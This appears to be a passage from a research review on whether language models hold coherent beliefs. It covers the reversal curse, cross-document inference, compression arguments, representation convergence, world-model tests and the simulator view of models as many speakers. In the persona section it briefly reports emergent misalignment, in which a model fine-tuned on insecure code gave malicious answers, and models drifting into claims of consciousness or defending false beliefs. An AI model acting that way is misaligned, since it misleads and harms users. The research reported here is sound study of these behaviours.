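The formula also leaves out how a model arrives at its predictions. A lookup table with a separate entry for each context could minimize the loss, and correcting one entry would not change the others. A language model uses the same weights in every context, so a training step that slightly changes the weights to fit one text also changes answers elsewhere. The effect on another answer is roughly proportional to how closely the direction of weight change that lowers the loss on the text aligns with the direction that makes that answer more likely. If these directions align for logically related questions, a model that learns a fact will also learn some of its consequences, although no term in the loss requires it.

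A fact and its reversal make a good test because one follows so simply from the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. Some facts always had the name first and others the description first, with 30 facts in each group and 30 paraphrases of each fact. A third group appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the order was reversed, it gave the right name 0.1% of the time and the right description 0.0% of the time.

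Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. This held for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and increasing the data set to 40,000 examples did not help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training text, and the company may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. However, Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

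Failing to recall who composed a piece doesn't contradict the claim that Uriah Hawthorne composed it. But if we read the model's probabilities as degrees of belief, they conflict. The model gives a high probability to Hawthorne having composed *Abyssal Melodies* when the question starts from his name, but gives him no higher probability than anyone else when it starts from the title. Both questions concern the same fact, so the model fails a paraphrase check. Berglund and colleagues caution that models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could in principle have drawn the conclusion without its answers showing it.

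Their tentative explanation is based on the loss. A training step on "A is B" depends on how well the model predicts B from A. It would be sensible for the same step to store information about A where the model represents B, but the step doesn't cause this because it wouldn't improve that prediction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained only on the forward relation has no preference for the correct reversed answer over the wrong ones.

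Larger training sets state many facts in both orders ("A is B" and "B is A"), which hides the reversal curse without removing it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that it would persist even in a model trained on the whole internet, because most facts are mentioned rarely. They propose training on each text a second time with its word order reversed but names kept intact.

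In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested which part of such remedies enables models to recover reversed facts. In one of their data sets, the training text contained 39,800 of 40,000 possible statements, so almost every fact appeared in both directions and only 200 reversals were missing. Models trained on next-token prediction still recovered close to none of the missing reversals. Models that also learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides recovered nearly all of them. But when the researchers stopped hiding the first entity in each fact, so that training never required the model to predict it, accuracy on reversals fell to 0%.

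They also examined the models that succeeded, and found that a model's internal states for the two directions of a fact were no more alike than its states for unrelated facts. They should be more alike if the model stored the fact once and could read it in either direction. A simple linear classifier also could not detect a consistent step from a fact to its reversal. The models seem to have stored two separate entries, although a linear test could miss a more complicated link, and these were small models, with at most 4 billion parameters. Still, even the successes fit the formula for the loss, since a model learned to answer the reversed question only when its training included something like it.

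### Facts combined across documents

Other experiments show much more sharing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No document identified the unknown city, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from it, so the model couldn't identify it from a single nearby city. After training, the model named the unknown cities correctly 56% of the time on average, with none of the distances in its context and no written reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food. The wrong options came from neighboring countries, and the model gave the right option an average probability of 57%.

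In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model only on inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14. The model could then often write down the function's definition. It could also calculate inputs from outputs, although it had never seen them in that order in training. They suggest that it avoided the reversal curse because the functions were simple and it already knew how to invert them.

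The training loss plausibly explains why a model can work out that City 50337 is Paris but not that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. Placing City 50337 at Paris helps to predict about 5,000 training examples, so training steps on many different documents push the weights in the same direction. The reversed fact about Barrington doesn't help to predict any of the training text. On this account, training makes a model's answers agree when a shared fact improves its predictions, and a logical connection alone is not enough.

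*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a result that fits this account. Models including GPT-4o learned invented facts separately, then answered questions that required combining two of them, such as where a person's spouse was born when one document names the spouse and another gives the birthplace. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also answered the combined questions well when they could reason in writing first, but did no better than chance when they couldn't. In the food questions about City 50337, by contrast, only the city's identity was new, and the model had known about French food since pretraining.

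Some evidence suggests that stronger models share more information between texts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots, then used them to infer which chatbot had produced example replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such ability. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. The reversal results are evidence against the pattern, since model size made no difference there.

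Sharing can also spread errors. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues trace both correct inferences from new facts and hallucinated ones to a single mechanism in five language models. The models learn to associate concepts that occur together, even when they are unrelated. If the people from some town in the training text all happen to play chess, a model may conclude that the next person from that town plays chess too. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's behavior in general. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and the model began to act as though it were living in that century. Its answers may well have been consistent with each other, but they became less accurate.

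### Changing the text or the loss

Researchers who train a model from scratch can control exactly which contradictions its training text contains. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, invented a language in which one can say only that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. They simulated 15 authors, each with a consistent ordering of the objects, who together wrote 100,000 texts. The simulated authors agreed about some of the objects and could disagree about the rest. Betz and Richardson made 60 such collections and trained a small model on each by having it fill in hidden words and complete texts. This training differs from pure next-word prediction, but it also rewards a model for matching text.

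They measured a belief by hiding the relation in a sentence such as "a comes before b" and reading off the probability that the model gave to "before". For a conditional belief, they put other sentences in front of that one. They then computed the average squared violation of several rules. The probabilities of "before" and "after" should sum to 1, reordering the sentences in front should not change the probabilities, and conditional beliefs should satisfy a version of the Bayes' rule check. The probability that a comes before c should also be at least the probability that a comes before b times the probability that b comes before c.

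The trained models were inconsistent even though each training text was consistent. They passed the negation check but clearly violated Bayes' rule and the rule about order, and some failed more than 15% of the checks on chains of three objects. Betz and Richardson compare this to a paradox of voting. Suppose three authors order three objects as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that follows the majority on each sentence therefore produces a circular order that none of the authors holds.

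However, the 15% figure overstates the incoherence. A model that copied the three authors' frequencies would give "a before b" a probability of 2/3, "b before c" 2/3 and "a before c" 1/3. It would break the rule for chains, because 2/3 × 2/3 is more than 1/3. But these probabilities are coherent, because they follow from giving each author's ordering a one-third chance of being right. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their rule for chains goes beyond the laws of probability. Violations of the other two rules are better evidence of incoherence.

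Betz and Richardson next trained the models on their own output. At each of 300 steps, a model received prompts made from sentences to which it already gave a high probability, and it wrote continuations. The researchers kept sentences from the texts the model scored highest, hid the relation in each, and trained the model to fill it in, mixing in some of the original text. Violations of the Bayes' rule check and the rule about order fell substantially, as did failures on chains. But when a conclusion followed from sentences the models were given, they still often gave it a probability well below 1, mainly when they had given it a very low probability beforehand.

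The benefit was clearest when a model had to learn something new. Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted an assumption all the authors had shared. Models that kept training on their own output came to believe it and adjusted related beliefs with little loss of coherence. Models that trained on the new statement alone also came to believe it, but their violations increased dramatically. In these models, shared weights were not enough to bring related beliefs into line with a new fact, and writing out its consequences and training on them worked much better.

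The kind of loss stayed the same throughout, and only the training text changed. When a model writes down what follows from its beliefs, the text contains both the beliefs and their consequences, in agreement. Training the model to predict that text makes its answers agree too. The answers can still be false, because they follow from whatever the model already believed. It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond a language with two relations and no synonyms.

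Another option is to add the missing penalty for contradictions to the loss. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on facts about the real world. In some runs he also penalized it by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by trading on the probabilities it gave to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim in Russian and English. At first, half of the runs went wrong, with some models answering 0.5 to everything and others becoming certain of claims that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Penalizing errors on claims of known truth mostly fixed this. Over ten runs, the average gap between the Russian and English answers was then about 0.08, compared with 0.23 in models trained on the facts alone, and accuracy was as good.

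When models trained on the facts alone, their accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but the gap between languages did not shrink from its original 0.19. Penalizing errors on claims whose truth was known, without also penalizing the trader's profit, did not shrink it either. The study is a single-author preprint about a small model. Dragonevskiy found the method less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four lost much of its accuracy.

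## Whether better compression leads to one world model

Pretraining doesn't penalize contradictions directly, but it could still discourage them if contradictory beliefs take more space to store than coherent ones. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, and one coherent theory is shorter than a long list of separate facts. By this argument, better predictors should replace their lists with theories and eventually arrive at a single coherent model of the world.

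### What the best compressor keeps

Prediction and compression are almost exactly equivalent. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model. If the model gives a token probability q, the sender can transmit it in about −log₂ q bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Apart from the choice of unit, the next-token loss is the average number of bits per token, so lowering the loss shortens the message. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 work and cites a study that found a linear relation between how well language models compress text and how well they do on benchmarks.

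However, the receiver also needs the model to decode the data. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, therefore adds the length of the model to the length of the encoded data. The next-token loss measures only the length of the encoded data, so a model with spare capacity can store thousands of separate facts in its weights without increasing the loss. This weakens the pressure towards short theories but does not remove it, because a theory, unlike a list of facts, also predicts statements that the model has never seen.

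A theory is worth storing when it takes fewer bits than the statements it replaces. Suppose a collection contains 200 statements, and storing each one separately takes 20 bits, for a total of 4,000. If a 1,000-bit rule generates 190 of them, storing the rule and the 10 exceptions takes 1,000 + 10 × 20 = 1,200 bits. In this case, the argument is right that the best compressor replaces the list with a theory.

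Now suppose that half the statements come from each of two camps, and each camp has its own consistent theory, which takes 1,000 bits to state. Storing one theory and treating the other camp's 100 statements as exceptions takes 3,000 bits. Storing both theories, with one bit per statement to record which camp made it, takes 2,200 bits. The best compressor therefore keeps both world models.

| Statements | Stored singly | One rule plus exceptions | Two rules plus a label per statement |
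|---|---|---|---|
| 200, half from each camp | 4,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 2,200 bits |
| 200, a quarter from the smaller camp | 4,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,200 bits |
| 2,000, a quarter from the smaller camp | 40,000 bits | 11,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

The last two rows show that more data can lead a compressor to keep more theories. When the smaller camp has made only 50 statements, its theory takes more bits to store than it saves. With ten times as much text, the same theory saves 7,000 bits. Learning the views of even quite small groups should therefore improve compression for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

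Real camps also agree about most things, which makes the conclusion less dramatic. If two 1,000-bit theories have 800 bits in common, a compressor can store those bits once and fit both theories into 1,200 bits. This produces one model of the world with two versions of the disputed part. That model can be perfectly coherent about what each camp would say. But nothing about compression makes the model settle which camp is right, so its own answers may change depending on which theory a question brings out.

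### Random and systematic mistakes

Krestnikov tested how models handle rival theories. He trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the mistakes were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. A model has to store random mistakes one at a time, like the exceptions in the example above, whereas systematic mistakes form a rival theory about as short as the true one.

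Krestnikov measured how strongly a model favored the truth by dividing the probability it gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Researchers often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one instead, which can be misleading. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and splits the other half evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong one gets 5%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

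A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions over ones with random mistakes. Three smaller models scored between 18.6% and 44.1%, partly because small models assign probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. Against systematic mistakes, the four models scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so none favored the correct solutions. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast, scoring 54% to 57% against random mistakes but only 49% to 51% against systematic ones.

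Krestnikov found a similar result with ordinary text. He trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a fixed scheme in which France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models assigned a higher probability to the true paragraph than to its altered version in 46% to 49% of pairs. How often a pattern appeared in training mattered much more than whether it was true. In the mathematical experiments, when systematic mistakes outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the model gave the mistake the higher probability in 90% of pairs.

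These results match what the example predicts for two camps of equal size, but they don't show that compression is the cause. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after his own checks contradicted them. If models preferred shorter theories, longer false rules should lose more probability to the truth. He tested rules that required memorizing 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions probabilities of 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, with no upward trend. The 55.6% is also an exception to his main finding, because the model preferred the truth to a single consistent false rule, and he has no explanation for it.

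The mistakes' predictability seems to matter more than the length of the rule behind them. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer the training text gave. Models could learn this pattern, and the share of probability on correct solutions fell to about 44%. But the correct solution was more probable than the mistake the pattern selected, and the drop may partly reflect lower confidence in the right answer.

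Even the preference for truth over random mistakes is weak evidence that better prediction favors the truth. A perfect predictor of the training text would also score 50% here, so the extra nine points are a departure from perfect prediction, and a model that predicted the text better might lose them.

### Whether different networks converge

The final step of the compression argument is that better predictors converge on one model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related claim about representations, the lists of numbers a neural network converts its inputs into. It proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learned from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

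Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size. This last reason is close to the compression argument, and it would add the pressure towards short theories that the next-token loss lacks.

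To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues listed each item's nearest neighbors in each network and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. If each network lists ten neighbors for a photo of a beach and four are the same, that photo scores 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled each other more. They also compared how language models represented Wikipedia captions with how vision models represented the matching images. Language models that predicted text better resembled the vision models more, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

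They also prove that some networks converge in an idealized world. A network that learns which observations occur together can set the similarity of its representations of observations a and b according to log [P(a | b) / P(a)], which measures how much more likely a becomes when b is nearby. If every event has exactly one image and one description, these quantities are the same for images and text, so networks trained on either will learn the same structure. But this assumption excludes the two camps, who describe the same event in incompatible ways.

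Later tests support a weaker form of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider networks have more dimensions in which accidental matches can arise. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data so that items no longer matched their partners. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

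Even agreement about neighbors may be limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that image and text models agree less as the collection of items grows, because they share broad categories but order the items within them differently. It also found that recent language models no longer match vision models better as they get stronger. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that they still do if the captions are clean and informative. In both studies, however, image and text models agreed less with each other than two models of the same kind did.

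Similar representations also don't guarantee similar conclusions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs in similar ways but disagreed in their reasoning. Untrained networks were even more alike, scoring 0.864 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design, although Gröger and colleagues found that the measure is sensitive to width. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns on philosophical grounds that the hypothesis may rest on mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

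Even if the hypothesis were true, it would be only indirect evidence about epistemic coherence, because it concerns agreement between networks rather than agreement among one network's own answers. Two networks could both place Paris close to France and still each give the outcomes of an election probabilities that sum to 1.2. Networks that converge may also share errors.

### Accurate predictions without the right model

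Researchers can test the compression argument more directly by training a network on data from a world whose rules they know. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the streets of Manhattan. Its transformers learned from sequences that gave a taxi's starting point, destination and every turn. Every ride obeyed the same street map, so there were no rival theories to learn. The transformers' top predictions were legal turns nearly 100% of the time. A transformer trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

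Vafa and colleagues then ran, in effect, a consistency check. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. They call the check a test of compression, because a network with the right map would treat the two routes as the same situation. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

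These failures had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes remained valid. Language models of the time showed a similar gap between performance and consistency. When the clues fully determined the answer, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in the set, but it scored 0.21 on the compression test, below the 0.33 of the weaker GPT-3.5.

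The gap was even clearer in physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of their distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses.

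Their experiments with the board game Othello offer a possible explanation. Networks that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but in a way that still gave the right set of legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together situations that allow the same next tokens, even when the situations differ in other ways. Such a network has compressed its data by discarding information about the world that it rarely needs to predict the next token.

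*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits partly to the network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. When given a long record of past positions, their transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When limited to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces. Both are coherent accounts of the same orbits, so training the transformer to predict well did not determine which one it learned.

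The taxi network may also have had a more accurate map than its routes suggested. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the network trained on random walks and found one there. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from these states at least 90% of the time. When they edited the states to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. It made mistakes because it stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns and sometimes mixed them up, especially late in long rides when the taxi was still far from its destination. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression test score from 0.52 to 0.69.

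The network trained on shortest routes was the better route planner but had a much poorer map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections with the same reliability. Good performance on the training task therefore did not require an accurate map. The random-walk network shows that an accurate map is not enough for coherence either, because a network can store a single consistent model of its world and still contradict itself when it loses track of its position.

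## Language models as simulators of many speakers

Just as the taxi network had to track the taxi's location, a network that predicts human writing has to track who is writing, because the next word depends on the writer's opinions as well as on the facts. Some researchers therefore describe a language model as a simulator, which infers from the context who is speaking and continues as that speaker would. If two contexts suggest speakers who disagree, the model's answers will contradict each other because they accurately reflect that disagreement.

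### Inferring the author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no labels showing who had written them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first type of writer, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear classifier could identify the type of writer from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

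The network had learned all three sets of beliefs and used the one that suited the article. Andreas argues that there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to hold a belief about any proposition. His third type of author also shows that simulating authors well does not guarantee coherence even within one text, since a model that accurately predicts people who contradict themselves will reproduce their contradictions.

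Other contradictions are plain mistakes. A version of GPT-3 wrote that a narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas attributes such errors to a failure to model any author with coherent beliefs.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adds that a model need not settle on one speaker. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object for a game of 20 questions, and the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Someone who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the model likewise maintains many possible characters, and that each new piece of text rules some out.

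These accounts differ in how much they claim. Andreas claims that some of the model's internal states represent an author's beliefs and influence what it writes. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally, and offer role-play as a way of describing its behavior without treating it as human. They write mainly about models that have only been pretrained, and hold that such a model has no beliefs of its own. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace the broadest version to the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022). On this view, the model is an engine that can generate a vast range of characters but is distinct from all of them, as the laws of physics are distinct from the objects that obey them.

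### Better predictors can disagree with themselves more

Suppose two speakers contribute to the training text. One affirms a claim A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. If the context makes the first speaker likely to degree w, the best prediction is

w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.7w.

If one context makes the first speaker 80% likely and another makes that speaker 30% likely, the model gives A a probability of 0.76 in the first context and 0.41 in the second, a gap of 0.35. Its probabilities for A in the first context and not-A in the second are 0.76 and 0.59, which sum to 1.35.

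A better predictor may detect enough detail to identify each speaker with certainty. If the first speaker wrote the first text and the second speaker wrote the second, its answers are 0.9 and 0.2. The gap between them has doubled to 0.70, although both answers are now better predictions.

The gap does not double for every pair of texts. If the figures of 80% and 30% are accurate, a random pair with one text of each kind has the same author 38% of the time, and the better predictor's answers then agree exactly. In the other 62% of pairs they are 0.70 apart, so the average gap is 0.43. That is a smaller increase, but the less skilled predictors are still the more coherent ones:

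| Predictor | Average gap between the two contexts | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 0 | 0.68 |
| Knows how likely each speaker is | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Identifies the speaker | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The increase stops once the model identifies every speaker, because its answers cannot differ by more than the speakers' answers do. The contradictions also arise only if a new context changes the weighting w between the question about A and the question about not-A. In any single context, the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1, because an average of coherent credences is coherent.

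### One character or one more speaker

Developers then train a chatbot to answer as a helpful assistant. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin describe an account they attribute to Marks and colleagues (2026), in which pretraining teaches a model a range of characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They stress that the later training shifts weight towards the Assistant without removing the other personas.

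Even so, the shift could remove most contradictions. Suppose the Assistant affirms A with probability 0.7 and gets 90% of the weight in both contexts, with the two original speakers sharing the rest as before. The model then affirms A with probabilities 0.706 and 0.671, a gap of 0.035, which is a tenth of what it was. But if an unusual conversation reduces the Assistant's weight to 50% in the second context, the probability there falls to 0.555 and the gap grows to about 0.15. Coherence therefore depends on how much of the weight the Assistant keeps across contexts.

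Coherence also depends on whether the character has an opinion. Training can make the Assistant polite and helpful in every conversation without determining whether it thinks a particular painting is genuine. Like the object in the game of 20 questions, that opinion may not exist until someone asks, and it may then depend on how the question is worded.

Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that the Assistant is a fairly stable character but that models can shift out of it. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and found that the models' internal states varied most with how close the role was to the usual assistant. When repeatedly asked in one conversation to examine its own experience, Qwen 3 32B drifted away from the assistant end of this scale and began to say that it was conscious. It stopped saying so when the researchers prevented its internal state from drifting.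 Narrow training can also bring out a different character. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Few of those answers involved code, so the malicious character was probably already available from pretraining.

If models only ever played roles, we might expect a model playing Charles Darwin to represent Darwin's beliefs as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal states. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and gave it false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous ether transmits light. On their scale,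 the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers written in character made it identify itself as that character about 98% of the time, but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's worldview and descriptions of itself, raised the score by 0.12. In a version of the model with emergent misalignment, the score of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When told that many experts disagreed, the model defended its false claims 14% of the time after the simple fine-tuning, 62% after the more thorough training, and 56% with emergent misalignment.

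Ordinary role-play therefore seems to leave a shared stock of facts mostly intact. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their placement of the statements in the user's part of the conversation may also be a problem. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin found that a model's internal signal for its own character was largely absent while it processed the user's words. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored the statements as the model's own words.

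A conversation can have a larger effect on how a model represents the topic under discussion. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed to Google's Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious or a god. At the start, a probe separated correct from incorrect answers. By the end, it classified answers about the conversation's topic the wrong way round, but its classification of basic science answers was mostly unaffected. A science fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. These results fit the finding about Darwin if models represent well-established facts the same way for every speaker but represent disputed matters according to the current speaker. Contradictions would then occur mainly on questions where people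 disagree.

### What holds the beliefs

Whether two conflicting answers are incoherent also depends on whether they belong to the same believer. That believer could be the model itself, meaning its weights and design. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that chatbots can have "quasi-beliefs", but that these belong to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of his reasons is that the same model behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent character.

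Beckmann and Butlin defend three other candidates without choosing among them. A virtual instance is one model's activity in one conversation. An instance-persona is the part of that activity in which a single persona is active. A model-persona is the machinery in a model that produces a persona, so the same Assistant can take part in thousands of conversations at once.

| What holds the beliefs | Conflict between separate conversations | Conflict within one conversation |
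|---|---|---|
| The model | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| A thread | Two believers disagree | Incoherent, even if the service switches models |
| A virtual instance | Two believers disagree | Incoherent if the same model gave both answers |
| An instance-persona | Two believers disagree | Incoherent if the persona stayed the same |
| A model-persona | Incoherent if the persona was the same | Incoherent if the persona stayed the same |

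The table assumes that nothing in the conversations justifies the difference, but a model-persona can learn different things in different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who give the same persona credible but incompatible reports of a recent event, so that it believes the event happened in one conversation and not in the other. They compare this to a person whose beliefs change over time because of new experiences. The comparison is reasonable when the conversations contain different evidence, but not when the persona's answers differ because one user wrote formally and the other did not.

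The argument for attributing beliefs to the conversation is that it contains much of what a belief needs. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a model passes rich internal information from each token to later ones, but if another model takes over the conversation, it cannot use this information and has to reread the text. In another of their small experiments, they edited the stored record of a persona that claimed to be conscious, without changing the text of the conversation. The model had called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was, but after the edit it always called itself a language model.

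*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that models also rely on the text to judge how strong their evidence is. Seeing 48 heads in 64 coin tosses supports the same estimate as seeing 6 in 8, but a few more tosses should change the estimate less after 64 tosses than after 8. In open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary counted for as much as a few dozen individual observations, whether it reported 8 or 64. The models recovered the weight of the evidence from the text each time they reread it, and the largest models tested were no closer to the right weight than the smallest. A belief of this kind is hard to locate in a model's parameters alone. Smolin and Wilder compared copies of a model that shared the beginning of a chain of reasoning, and they also conclude that attributing beliefs to individual instances is sometimes useful.

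For someone relying on the answers, the choice matters less, because two conflicting answers contain an error whoever holds the beliefs.

### Whether the view can excuse any contradiction

The simulator view is compatible with every possible result unless something limits how finely a model can be divided into speakers. If a model affirms A in one conversation and denies it in the next, one can always say that two different characters answered. The risk of explaining away incoherence like this is greater if coherence helps determine what counts as a believer, as it does for Chalmers. Beckmann and Butlin describe a related approach, which attributes beliefs wherever doing so predicts behavior well, but on the condition that the system is not divided too finely.

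Researchers can test this view if they identify the speakers before they see the disputed answers. Andreas could do this because the network's state partway through an article indicated the type of author. With a chatbot, researchers could use the style of the prompt or a signal inside the model to predict which character will answer and how its answers will differ.

If a model simulates only a few speakers, its answers to different questions should also change together as the context changes. Suppose one speaker affirms claim A with probability 0.9 and claim B with probability 0.3, while the other affirms A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6. A context that makes the first speaker 80% likely should produce probabilities of 0.76 for A and 0.36 for B. A context that makes that speaker 30% likely should produce 0.41 for A and 0.51 for B. No mixture of the two speakers produces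 0.76 for A and 0.51 for B in the same context. A third speaker could account for this result, but if every new contradiction requires a new speaker, the explanation doesn't predict anything.

Some evidence suggests that answers do change together. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training models on reactions stemming from one core belief changed much besides those reactions. In two of the three areas studied, the new belief also predicted behavior outside the questionnaire that measured it.

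Testers can also hold the speaker fixed by stating who is answering, keeping the style the same and averaging over neutral rewordings. Contradictions caused by a change of speaker should then mostly disappear. Any that remain could still come from accurately imitating speakers who contradict themselves, but in that case the model should contradict itself on the same questions as people do.

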